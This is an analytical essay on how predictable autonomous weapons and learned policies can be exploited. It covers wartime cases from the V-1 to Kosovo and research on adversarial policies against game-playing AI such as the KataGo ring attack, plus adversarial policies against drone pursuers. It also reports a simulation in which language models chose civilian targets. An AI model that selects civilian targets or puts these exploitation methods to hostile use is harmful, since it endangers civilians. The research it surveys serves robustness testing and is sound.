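Fighters sheltered near protected sites before autonomous weapons existed. Everybody knows that the law protects hospitals, and the law also forbids using civilians to shield military objectives. Autonomous weapons can make the boundaries of the shelter more certain. A launcher crew 400 metres from a hospital cannot be sure what a human pilot will decide, but it can be sure that a munition programmed not to strike within 500 metres of a hospital will not attack. The army could make the limit less predictable by varying the part of the margin that exceeds what civilian protection requires,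 but varying the required part would randomly endanger patients.

### An ally in the same airspace

An allied helicopter pilot, like the crew at the border fence, needs to know where a drone will be. She could still collide with it even if she knew it would never attack a friendly aircraft.

A drone's owner can tell a pilot which airspace the drone will use without telling her its route. For example, the drone might stay below 300 metres over a particular forest between two and three o'clock, moving as it likes within that space. A larger space makes the drone harder for the enemy to find, but it leaves the pilot less room to fly and may keep her out of a valley where she has wounded soldiers to collect.

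Alternatively, a computer at headquarters could draw a random route before take-off and send it to the pilot. The pilot would then know the route, but an enemy who had not seen it could not predict it. However, the route could leak, and a drone would have to depart from it to dodge a missile.

### Secrets that leak

The owner of an autonomous system can be unpredictable to an enemy by hiding a fixed rule or by choosing moves at random. The two look the same to the enemy until it learns the rule. In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in his writing on military communications that a secure system should remain secure even if the enemy knows its whole design. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) traces the modern idea of security through transparency to him but concedes that hiding how a system works can help protect it.

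His test favours random moves when applied to weapons. If a drone draws its moves at random during flight, an enemy who steals its software learns only the odds of each move, provided he cannot reproduce the drone's random-number generator. He could predict every move if the drone followed a hidden fixed rule instead. Even with random moves, the stolen software will show him the envelope, which has to remain in place because it protects people.

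The argument therefore works fully only when every action in the envelope would be acceptable on its own, there is real variety among the permitted actions, and the limits do not give the enemy a useful place to hide. A missile far from its target and far from any town comes close to meeting these conditions. In the valleys, the commander can still have some of each kind of predictability, but she has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

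### Are autonomous weapons "unpredictable by design"?

Campaigners claim in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* that these weapons are "unpredictable by design", because their makers program them to stay one step ahead of enemy systems. They also argue that learned algorithms interact with a changing battlefield in ways that are extremely difficult to predict.

Makers do have a motive to program weapons to move unpredictably. A missile that weaves is harder to hit, and training a drone against a capable simulated opponent often produces a policy that varies its moves, because the opponent exploits predictable ones. But the campaigners name no weapon that its makers programmed this way, and the Harpy follows a simple rule about radar emissions. The campaigners also don't distinguish how a weapon moves from what it attacks. A designer may want a drone to approach from an unexpected side, but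 has no reason to want it to attack an unexpected object, which would waste the drone and could kill the wrong people. Their claim is plausible as a description of tactics, but they give no evidence that makers randomise whom their weapons attack.

Their point about learned algorithms has better support, although it concerns unpredictability that nobody designed. Holland Michel, who wrote a later UNIDIR study of data problems in autonomous systems, said when it was published that the systems' failure modes were "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This judgment comes from research on how such systems work, not from a count of battlefield failures.

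Simulations of a different kind of military AI support the same conclusion. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which language models acted for the warring nations and chose what to attack. All three models chose civilian objects, but LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. These were general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, not designed to be erratic. Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how systems adapted for military use would behave, but they suggest that a buyer could get very different outcomes from two models offered for the same job.

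Competition could still lead militaries to build unpredictability into a weapon's effects. If drones choose their routes at random but one of three valleys has been excluded, a commander who keeps losing drones because only two remain has a reason to allow the third again.

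## Wartime cases in which an enemy learned the pattern

Enemies exploited predictable weapons long before anyone called a weapon autonomous. In some of the best-documented cases they beat machines that could not change course, and in others they beat trained crews whose headquarters had ordered them to keep flying the same route.

### A flying bomb that could not dodge

On 13 June 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London. The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft packed with explosive. Its launch crew set the course beforehand, and it could not turn after the first moments of flight. Air Marshal Hill, who ran the defence, wrote in his official despatch, *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (1948), that gunners had "targets that could not dodge" for the first time in the war.

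By 12 June, before the first V-1 arrived, British reconnaissance aircraft had photographed 66 of the newer launching sites, 42 of which pointed at London. But the Air Ministry expected the bombs to fly at 6,000 feet or more, and they came in at 2,000 to 3,000 feet. That was too high for light guns, and so low that the bombs crossed the heavy gunners' view before they could aim. The bombs also gained speed in flight, from about 200 miles per hour at the ramp to about 340 at the English coast and about 400 by the time they reached London.

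So the British could predict the path of a V-1 and still miss it. In the first five weeks, fighters shot down most of the V-1s that were destroyed, and about as many bombs reached London as the defences brought down. On 13 July Hill decided to move the guns from the hills south of London to the coast without consulting the Air Staff, who told him afterwards that he should have. The heavy guns were firing from their new positions by dawn on 17 July. On the coast the gunners had a clearer view and less clutter on their radar. They could also use proximity-fused shells, which burst near a target and were too dangerous to fire inland. For the first six days the defences did worse than in the week before the move, because the fighters had lost part of the area where they could attack, but the guns then improved quickly.

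| Period | Bombs reported by the defences | Brought down | Reached London |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 15 July 1944 | 2,934 | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| 16 July to 5 September 1944 | 3,791 | 58.6% | 28.5% |
| 16 September 1944 to 14 January 1945 | 638 | 63.2% | 10.5% |
| 3 to 29 March 1945 | 125 | 72.8% | 10.4% |

These are Hill's figures, and they leave out bombs that crashed before the British saw them. ibiblio's *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, a table compiled from British and German sources, lists 10,492 bombs launched and 7,488 observed by the defences.

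Better radar, fuses and aiming equipment explain much of the rise in the guns' success. The V-1's fixed course also helped, because the bombs flew straight from known sites to a known city and Hill knew which stretch of coast they would cross. He could put hundreds of guns there and leave other places thinly defended. On 28 August, 97 bombs approached and four reached London.

The Germans could not make the V-1 turn, so they changed where they launched it. From 8 July bombers released V-1s from the east, around the guns, and Hill had to extend his defences up the coast as far as Great Yarmouth. On Christmas Eve about 50 bombers launched V-1s towards Manchester from off the coast north of the Wash, where he had no special defences. All thirty bombs that the British detected crossed the coast. Only one reached Manchester, but the attack killed 37 people. Hill thought that a series of attacks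 from new directions would have caused him real trouble. The Germans did not attempt one, and three weeks later the air-launching unit, short of fuel, stopped flying.

The V-1 had no crew to return and describe the guns. Hill, a British commander, suspected that the Germans never realised how few of these later bombs were getting through, though he acknowledged that they might have known and carried on anyway. He also records that by late summer the German press was allowed to report that the Allies had found a counter-measure.

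Russia's Shahed-type attack drones are the closest modern equivalent of the V-1. Many fly slowly and noisily along pre-set routes to fixed targets. Ukraine set up networks of microphones to track their engines and posted machine-gun crews in pickup trucks along the likely approaches. Russia then flew the drones higher, out of machine-gun range, planned longer and more winding routes, and mixed in cheap decoys. Ukraine in turn began to chase them with small interceptor drones. Russian planners can change a route before any sortie, so knowing one night's path may be of little use the next. Most public counts of drones shot down come from Ukraine's air force, and the reasons for Russia's changes are largely inferred from what its drones did next.

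### Mines that counted ships

Engineers were already building unpredictability into weapons during the same war. In 1945, American B-29 bombers dropped mines into Japanese waters in Operation Starvation. Some mines responded to a ship's magnetism and others to its noise. According to WW2 Days' *U.S. Sea Mining Targets Japanese Ships*, mine crews set them with a random mix of arming delays (one to 30 days) and ship counts (one to nine). A mine with a ship count of five ignored the first four ships that would have set it off and exploded under the fifth.

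This spoiled the usual way of clearing a channel, in which a minesweeper imitates a ship and sets the mines off at a safe distance. If the nine counts were equally common and each pass of the sweeper counted as one ship, four mines in nine would remain after five passes. The crew would need nine passes to be sure of clearing the armed mines, and a mine with a 30-day delay could still arm itself the following week.

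The Naval Historical Society of Australia reports that about a tenth of the mines dropped from the air fell on land, which gave the Japanese complete intelligence on how they worked. By the end of the war Japan had 20,000 men and 349 ships sweeping, and was still vulnerable. The Japanese could learn the range of possible settings from a captured mine, but not which setting had been used on a mine in the harbour mouth. The design therefore passed Kerckhoffs's test, which requires a system to remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

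The counters were only partly responsible for the campaign's success. From May 1945 the Americans also used mines that reacted to the change in water pressure under a ship, and the Japanese could not sweep those in the usual way. They slowed their ships to a speed they thought safe and dragged mines out of channels with bottom trawls. A drawback of the random settings was that they affected which ship a mine sank as well as when, so a mine could let four warships pass and then sink a ferry.

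### American routes over North Vietnam

Human crews can be as predictable as a V-1, and an enemy who learns their routine can become predictable too. In 1966, American F-105 bombers repeatedly attacked North Vietnam by the same approaches. According to Kunsan Air Base's *Operation Bolo*, analysts in Hanoi had learned to tell the F-105s, which were easier targets, from F-4 fighters by their radio frequencies and call signs. North Vietnam's MiG-21 pilots attacked F-105s loaded with bombs and fought only when they had a clear advantage.

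Colonel Robin Olds, who commanded a wing of F-4s, used that habit against the MiGs. On 2 January 1967 his fighters flew into North Vietnam on an F-105 strike's usual route, at its usual height and in its usual formation, carrying the F-105s' jamming equipment. MiGs came up to meet them. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force says in *Operation Bolo* that the F-4s shot down seven MiG-21s in 12 minutes, about half of the North's operational force, without loss. Four days later, F-4s posing as a reconnaissance flight shot down two more. These are American claims. The museum adds that MiG activity then fell sharply for several months.

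Olds deceived the analysts' sensors, which misidentified one aircraft as another. The deception worked because the North Vietnamese reacted to F-105s so consistently. Kadena Air Base, summarising a book by the American general William Momyer, adds that the planners timed the sweep to follow the Christmas and New Year pause, after which MiG activity had been heavy in the past.

Almost six years later, the same air force sent B-52 bombers to Hanoi in a single line. The campaign, Linebacker II, began on 18 December 1972. President Nixon wanted to force North Vietnam back to peace talks before Congress could cut off money for the war. In *Patterns and Predictability*, Drenkowski, who had flown B-52s in the war, and Grau give a night-by-night account that draws on American records and the report of the chief Soviet air-defence adviser in Hanoi.

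| Night in December 1972 | B-52s | How they flew | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–19 | 129 | Single line, one route and altitude | 3 |
| 19–20 | 93 | Unchanged | 0 |
| 20–21 | 72 | Unchanged | 6 |
| 21–22 | 30 | Unchanged, except for a new exit route | 2 |
| 26–27 | 120 | Four approaches, seven attack routes, varied heights | 2 |
| 27–28 | 60 | Several headings, heights and exits | 2 |

On the first four nights, 11 of 324 B-52 sorties ended in a loss, or 3.4%. The bombers then attacked less defended places for three nights without losses and stayed on the ground on Christmas night. From 26 December to the end of the campaign, four of 300 sorties ended in a loss, or 1.3%.

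The route was the most obvious part of the pattern, but crews also had to switch on and test all their jammers at a set point before reaching enemy airspace. This made a huge bloom on radar screens, so the defenders knew a raid was about half an hour away. After dropping their bombs, the B-52s made a hard turn, which Drenkowski traces to 1945, when it helped the crew over Hiroshima escape the blast of their own bomb. Over Hanoi there was no such blast, and the turn pointed the jamming antennas away from the missiles below. The Soviet adviser, General Anatoliy Khyupenen, wrote that American aviation used "four templates", which let the defenders detect it in time and fight it successfully. Drenkowski and Grau take him to mean the identical routes, speeds, headings and tactics.

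Many of the people flying the missions saw the problem. HistoryNet describes a meeting at the U-Tapao base in Thailand where a speaker explained that Strategic Air Command headquarters in Omaha, Nebraska, kept the common routes and formations "for ease of planning". An airman named Strickland replied that the enemy was using the same plan, for ease of tracking and shooting them down. Brigadier General Glenn Sullivan, who commanded the division there, had also passed on requests for changes, without result. The change came when Strategic Air Command finally handed most of the planning to the Eighth Air Force on Guam.

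The new routes still explain only part of the fall in losses. The bombers began to attack missile sites on 27 December, the North fired few missiles the next night, and on the last night the bombers attacked targets away from Hanoi. Improvements to the North's defenses had also raised the earlier losses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Linebacker II* mentions a new fire-control radar, introduced in secret, that made the missiles more accurate.

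The two sides also disagree about how many B-52s were shot down, with the US Air Force recording 15 and North Vietnam claiming 34. Drenkowski and Grau think the true number is between 22 and 27, counting aircraft that returned too badly damaged to fly again. Khyupenen relied on North Vietnamese figures for some of his details, so his account is more reliable on how the raids looked from the ground than on how many bombers were lost.

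### Radars that switched on, and an aircraft that kept its route

Air-defence crews have patterns too. A battery of radar-guided missiles has to switch on its radar to aim, which reveals its position each time. Syria began moving such batteries into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in April 1981, after Israel had shot down two Syrian helicopters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War*.

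According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, Israel flew remotely piloted aircraft into the Bekaa Valley in the months before the attack to make the Syrians turn their radars on. The Israelis plotted each battery's position and recorded its signals, which helped them build jammers. On 9 June 1982 they sent decoy drones that looked like fighters on radar. The Syrians turned their radars on again, and this time an Israeli strike force was waiting. *Mole Cricket 19*, on the commercial aviation site MiGFlug, says that Israel destroyed 17 of 19 batteries and lost no aircraft. Such popular accounts largely follow the Israeli version, and the figures for Syrian fighters shot down vary.

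The decoys of 9 June deceived Syrian sensors. The intruders on the earlier flights were real aircraft, and the crews identified them correctly, but they gave away information by doing their job as they always did.

The United States and its allies used the same opening against Iraq in 1991, combining surprise and deception to make as many batteries as possible turn on their radars. *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (Lambeth, 2002), an article in the US Air Force's professional journal about the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD), reports that the allies detected nearly 100 radar emissions in the first four hours and fired more than 500 radar-homing missiles in the first day. By the sixth day, it reports, Iraqi radar emissions had dropped by 95%. Iraq's crews had mostly stopped using their radars within a week, but a battery can hardly aim with its radar off, so the change gave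 allied aircraft the safety they wanted above 10,000 feet.

Serbia began the Kosovo war of 1999 with its missile batteries dispersed and their radars mostly silent. This time it was the attackers who followed a predictable routine. On 27 March, the fourth night, Serbian missiles shot down an American F-117, the first stealth aircraft lost in combat. Stealth aircraft have shapes and coatings that return very little radar energy, but low-frequency radars can sometimes detect them from the side or from below.

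According to Lambeth, F-117s from the Aviano base in Italy had flown roughly the same transit routes four nights in a row. NATO's commander had banned flights over Bosnia to avoid endangering the 1995 peace agreement there, which left few other routes. A Serbian crew that knew which direction the planes would come from could have pointed its radars that way. Spotters in Italy had probably also reported the take-off.

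A learned route is a plausible but unestablished cause of the F-117's loss. Lambeth lists the route as an alleged error, alongside intelligence aircraft that could not track the missile batteries as they moved and a jamming aircraft that was 80 to 100 miles away. Haulman (2009), a US Air Force historian, in *Manned Aircraft Losses over the Former Yugoslavia, 1994-1999*, says only that the F-117 "might have become more vulnerable" because observers could report its route, because it turned, or because it opened its bomb bay. The Serbian commander, Colonel Zoltan Dani, who claimed the kill, had also modified his 1960s missile system to improve his chances.

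Lambeth's broader point about the war is better supported. He writes that limited airspace made the attackers highly predictable, and that rules against civilian damage often kept them from using the best attack headings. Real planners faced the problem of the three valleys here. They narrowed the routes for good political and humanitarian reasons, which left the defenders with fewer places to watch.

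NATO lost only one more manned aircraft to Serbian fire, an F-16 on 2 May, but Serbian crews kept learning. A squadron commander whose pilots hunted them told Lambeth that they improved at about the same rate as his own men.

### How quickly enemies learned, and why the pattern lasted

Enemies often started learning a pattern long before the battle in which they exploited it. North Vietnam's gunners hit few B-52s on the first night of Linebacker II and six on the third, but they had had more than two days to study the bombers' procedures, some of which Strategic Air Command had used in the region for six years. Israel's drones were over the Bekaa for months before the battle there. The Serbs, by contrast, had at most three nights of F-117 flights to watch, though they may have guessed the routes from a map. Counting only the days of fighting therefore often understates how much contact an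 enemy has had with a pattern.

Losses were a poor guide to whether the route was safe. Three B-52s fell on the first night and none on the second, but this gave planners in Omaha only weak evidence that the route was sound. If each of the 93 bombers on the second night had run the same risk as on the first, about 2.3%, there was still roughly a one-in-nine chance that all would come through. The record from earlier years was even more misleading. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that only one B-52 had been lost to a missile before December 1972, but most of the massed raids had been over South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, where the defences were weaker.

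How soon a pattern changed depended less on who noticed it than on who could change it. An Iraqi radar operator could protect himself by keeping his radar off, and most were doing so within six days. The B-52 crews recognised the danger early, but their headquarters controlled the plan, and the first raid on varied routes came eight days after the first raid. Politics constrained the F-117s' routes, and an officer who wanted a different one would have had to argue with NATO's commander about Bosnia. Nobody could alter a V-1's straight flight, so the Germans changed its launching point.

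A fleet of drones running one policy is more like the B-52s than the Iraqi radar crews, because a central office has to notice the pattern before anything changes. That office may be able to act much faster than Omaha did, but it will have no one like Strickland in the cockpit to report what the enemy is doing.

These cases are a biased sample, because historians write about the patterns that somebody exploited. Many armed forces have flown the same route for years because the enemy lacked the means to attack them or never noticed. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often predictability is fatal. They do show that a pattern can look safe for a long time and then lead to heavy losses within a few nights, when the enemy acquires a better radar or the bombers are sent somewhere the enemy is ready to defend.

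## Exploitability: measuring how badly a fixed policy can be beaten

The wartime cases show that enemies learned patterns and gained from them, but not how much any one pattern helped, because radar, weather and luck changed at the same time. In a game with fixed rules, researchers can measure how much a player's patterns help an opponent. They call this measure exploitability and often use it to test programs that have learned to play games.

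### Best response, value and exploitability

In a zero-sum game, one side loses whatever the other side wins. If one side plays a policy π and its opponent plays σ, the opponent wins *u*(σ, π) on average. The best response to π is the σ that maximizes *u*(σ, π).

Some games favour one side even when both play perfectly, so an opponent's winnings alone don't prove that π is a bad policy. The minimax value of the game, *v*, allows for this. It is what a best-responding opponent wins on average against the policy that holds such an opponent to the least. Exploitability is the difference between the two:

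exploitability(π) = max over σ of *u*(σ, π) − *v*

Suppose a program plays rock, paper, scissors for one pound a round. It plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. Both players have the same options, so the value of the game is zero.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | £0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | £0.10 |
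| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −£0.10 |

The best response is to play paper every time, which gives the program an exploitability of £0.10 a round. The program plays rock about twelve times in thirty rounds, compared with about ten for an even player. Few people watching would notice the difference, but over a thousand rounds the program loses about £100. A program that always played rock would have an exploitability of £1 a round.

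The program's preference for rock also wins it an average of £0.10 a round from anyone who always plays scissors. A player who mixes the three moves evenly and at random breaks even on average against everybody. To profit from an opponent's habits, a player has to give up the even mixture, which makes that player exploitable.

The same calculation applies to the drone that guards four sectors of border fence against a smuggler who can't see it. The smuggler scores one if he gets through and zero if the drone meets him. Against the equal draw he averages 0.75. No policy can hold him below that, because at least one sector always gets a quarter of the drone's time or less, so 0.75 is the value of the game. Against the draw that favours the first sector he can average 0.90, so its exploitability is 0.15. Against the fixed rota he can always get through, so its exploitability is 0.25, even though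 it gives every sector equal time.

A policy with a consistent bad habit can be more exploitable than one that acts at random. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper about a poker program that learns to exploit weak players, lists the most that a fully informed opponent could win from various simple programs at Leduc, a miniature form of poker. A program that played at random could lose 2.375 betting units a hand, while one the paper calls a "pair bluffer" could lose 3.208.

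Exact calculations like these are possible only in tiny games. Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*), and nobody can calculate a best response in it. Researchers instead freeze the policy, train a new program to beat it, and report how well that program does, which gives a lower bound on exploitability. If the program wins 90% of its games, the policy is at least that weak. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that the policy is hard to beat, because a better or longer-trained program might have succeeded.

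Exploitability also depends on what counts as losing. *GARIP* (2026), a paper on self-play training, notes that in some games a policy can look robust just by being passive. A patrol drone that never leaves its hangar can't be lured into an ambush, so a sensible score would also penalise it for failing to guard the fence.

### Why a strong player can be easy to exploit

Exploitability depends on how a policy performs against the opponent that would beat it most badly, even if the two have never met. Chess ratings, league tables and field trials instead measure average strength against the opponents a player happens to meet.

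Suppose a chess program beats every grandmaster but resigns if its opponent begins by advancing both rook's pawns. Grandmasters don't open that way, so the program would have the highest rating in the world, even though anyone who knew the trick could beat it. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a program held the top of the public ladder of an online strategy game for two months and beat the strongest human players. These results are good evidence that the program is strong, but weaker evidence of how it would do against an opponent trained only to beat it.

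Ratings can also mislead people because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) found such a cycle among programs they had trained to play competitive Pokémon, a video game in which two players pit teams of creatures against each other. In 100 games per pairing, one program beat a second 83–17, the second beat a third 83–17, and the third beat the first 62–38. The cycle appeared when every program used the same team, and the rankings became more orderly as the number of teams grew.

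If an army buys the winner of a tournament among three drones, it knows which of them does best against the other two, but not how well that drone would do against a fourth that an enemy could build.

### Robots that lost to an opponent lying on the ground

Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on a policy that no opponent can exploit.

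In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested how far this holds in practice, using simulated robots. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a two-legged runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had already trained both robots by self-play against old versions of each other. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it, rewarding the blocker only for the result. The new blocker could play against the runner but had no access to its network, and it trained for less than 3% as long as the runner had.

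The new blocker never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without the blocker touching it. The runner lost 86% of the time, compared with 47% against an ordinary blocker.

A blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move at all each won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behavior alone didn't explain the runner's losses. The researchers then blinded the runner to the blocker's position by replacing that reading with a fixed value. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, losing 78% of the time, but it beat the contorted one in 99% of games, because seeing its opponent's body had been making it fall. Measurements inside the runner's network supported this explanation, since the contorted blocker produced patterns of activity that an ordinary blocker rarely did.

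The runner had its opponent's true position throughout, and lost because its policy turned an accurate observation into a bad action.

The attack worked less well in other games. In sumo a wrestler who falls over loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead. One of its three opponents fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, fewer than ordinary opponents did. It also did poorly when the wrestlers were four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that policies are harder to attack when the adversary controls fewer of the numbers they observe. It controlled 15 in the four-legged game and 24 in the two-legged one. But four-legged robots are also steadier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

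Retraining the runner cut the contorted blocker's wins to about 10%. A new blocker, trained the same way against the retrained runner, tripped it up and won at least as often as the first blocker had.

### A superhuman Go program that lost to a weak player

The simulated robots were not highly skilled, so a much stronger policy might still have been safe. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones by enclosing them. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks further ahead from the promising moves. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network alone plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players, and that KataGo is much stronger than any human when its search examines 4,096 positions per move.

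An adversary trained from scratch against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weaker versions. It learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. The result could be dismissed as a quibble about scoring. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

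A second adversary, trained against the corrected program, gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. Human players would avoid the mistake, and even amateurs beat the adversary.

The adversary examined 600 positions per move in all the games below, which it played against KataGo without the rule about passing.

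| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

If the players take each colour equally often, the value of a game of Go is a 50% win rate. A 97.3% win rate against KataGo when it examined 4,096 positions therefore means that its exploitability was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

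More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not make it safe. The adversary still won most games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. They played only 50 games, so the adversary's true win rate could be from about 60% to 84%. A likely reason the extra search didn't stop the adversary is that the search relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges rings, looking further ahead helps only when the search reaches the capture itself.

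Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a professional-level Go program with a different type of neural network. Ring attacks beat it too, which suggests that KataGo's type of network is not the cause of the weakness. They suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would reveal its blind spots. They also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then prevent it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but it held up less well than the ring attack when KataGo searched more. By then, KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training, which stopped the original adversary but not newly trained ones.

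People can also use the ring attack. One of Wang's colleagues, a strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Luck or hidden information might protect a policy by making it harder to steer into a mistake. Go has neither, while Pokémon has both and also has players choose their moves at the same time. The best program Angliss and colleagues trained won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced one, and some against a player who had qualified for the World Championships. They also trained exploiters against four of their programs, starting each exploiter from a policy that imitated human players. After 3 million training steps, the exploiters were winning about 100% of their games. Strong human players could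 also adapt and beat the best program after enough consecutive games.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar tests on the fighting game Street Fighter. Policies trained against varied opponents were mostly harder to exploit than a policy trained in single-player mode, but an exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every one of them.

Self-play reduces exploitability in some games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker, a game of bluffing about numbers. Exploiters won about 1.0 unit a round, out of a possible 2, from a version of Solly trained for 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 from much later versions. *GARIP* compared several training methods for the board game Hex on an 11-by-11 board. After 10,000 rounds of training, every policy still lost to a new exploiter about 90% of the time. The paper attributes this to the game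 being too large for that amount of training without search. A battlefield has far more possible situations than a Hex board, so the Hex result is probably the better guide to weapons.

A third party can also attack a fixed policy. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added neutral units to battles in the video game StarCraft II. These units did not fight and saw only part of the battlefield, but they learned to disrupt one side through the space they shared with it. They cut the win rates of well-trained policies by 87% to 96% on four maps. In two simulated driving scenarios, the reductions were 80% and 40%. If the method worked against a weapon, an enemy could disrupt it using vehicles that the weapon has no reason to treat as hostile.

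The work closest to real weapons is on small drones. In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one drone to chase another and keep it in view. When the pursuer followed a simple written rule of always tracking its target directly, the evader learned to exploit the pursuer's delay in turning. It dashed behind the pursuer, slowed until the pursuer began to turn, and then circled just outside its field of view. Similar manoeuvres appeared when the researchers flew the learned policies on real drones without further training. The simulated arena was only six metres square, and an external camera system tracked the drones' positions in the real flights, so the tests were much easier than a battlefield.

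Tang and colleagues also found that training opponents shape a policy's weaknesses. In the simplest form of self-play, the evader stopped finding defences, and the pursuer kept it in view more than 90% of the time. Training that concentrated on the hardest opponents produced better drones overall, but left them slightly more vulnerable to simple scripted ones. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned pursuer had not learned to exploit a hovering target, probably because it had never met one in training. All the hand-written pursuers in the same tests did worse against a learned evader, and often crashed.

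Many interceptors now in development have trained only against easy targets. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many recent systems for teams of pursuers learn against evaders with deterministic policies. The interceptor in *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) trained against intruders flying at constant speed, which the paper acknowledges does not represent an adversarial scenario. How well such systems would perform against an enemy who had studied them is largely unknown.

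Larger combat systems are further behind the game programs. According to *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025), learned policies in combat simulations for wargaming had yet to surpass human players or hand-written programs. The US Air Force's experimental VISTA jet can fly live air-to-air engagements autonomously, but *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that it had not faced uncooperative adversaries. None of the experiments described here attacked a weapon in service.

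### From board games to weapons

An enemy who tried Wang's method against a munition would face different conditions than in Go, some of which would help him.

KataGo's policy stayed fixed while its adversary trained, and a weapon's policy is likely to stay fixed too. Gleave and colleagues note that engineers who build safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining doesn't introduce new faults. Weapons reviewers have the same reason to want a frozen policy. People can still withdraw the weapon after heavy losses, but as the B-52 raids showed, this can take them more than a week.

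Both players can see the whole Go board, so KataGo's adversary always knew what KataGo was responding to. An enemy on the ground doesn't know what a drone's camera has detected. Adversaries still beat the programs in Pokémon and StarCraft, where information is incomplete, but the researchers in those experiments could record who won each game. If a munition misses a launcher at night, the launcher's crew may not know whether their trick or the fog caused the miss.

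The adversary could also play KataGo as many times as its trainers' budget allowed. An enemy without a copy of a weapon's software can learn from it only once per sortie, so the weakest step in the argument from Go to weapons is the assumption that the enemy can practice as much. The argument still holds if the enemy captures a copy, builds a good imitation, or can spot the exploit by eye, as with a pursuer that turns slowly or bombers that always turn the same way after dropping their bombs.

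Wind, dust and jamming would ruin an exploit that depended on a precise sequence of movements. Go has no such noise, because a stone stays where the player puts it. An adversary can prepare for some of this noise by training with it. Tang and colleagues trained their drones with random errors of up to 10% in thrust and 30% in rotation speed, and the evader's tactics carried over from simulation to real flight. Noise probably protects a weapon against exploits that require precision but does little against cruder ones.

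Losing a game does the adversary no harm, so it can lose thousands while it learns. In war, a failed exploit may kill the person who tries it. Suppose an exploit works with probability *p*, gains *G* when it succeeds and loses *L* when it fails. It is worth trying only if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*. A missile crew who would lose ten times as much by failing as they would gain by succeeding need an exploit that works at least 91% of the time. If the enemy risks only a cheap decoy, and would lose a tenth of what he would gain, an exploit that works 10% of the time is worth trying. The risk of death therefore deters people from experimenting near a weapon much more than it deters them from sending machines.

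In war, unlike in Go, one side's gain also need not equal the other's loss. A launcher crew wants to survive, while their government might gain more if the munition hit a bus. A munition could be very hard to evade but very easy to bait, so its exploitability depends on what the enemy wants from it. An operating envelope limits some of these losses, but an enemy can still make a munition waste itself.

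Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, in which case their result would exaggerate the danger to other systems. Tseng and colleagues, however, give reasons to think that Go should be one of the easier domains in which to build a robust program. KataGo plays far better than any human, its opponent has only a limited set of legal moves each turn, and all its training has been against an opponent. Most military systems lack all three advantages. Tseng and colleagues' argument seems stronger, especially now that exploiters have beaten strong programs in several other games, though all of those programs learned mainly by playing. A weapon that follows a few hand-written rules, like the Harpy, avoids the strange failures of a large network, but an enemy can work out its rules much more easily.

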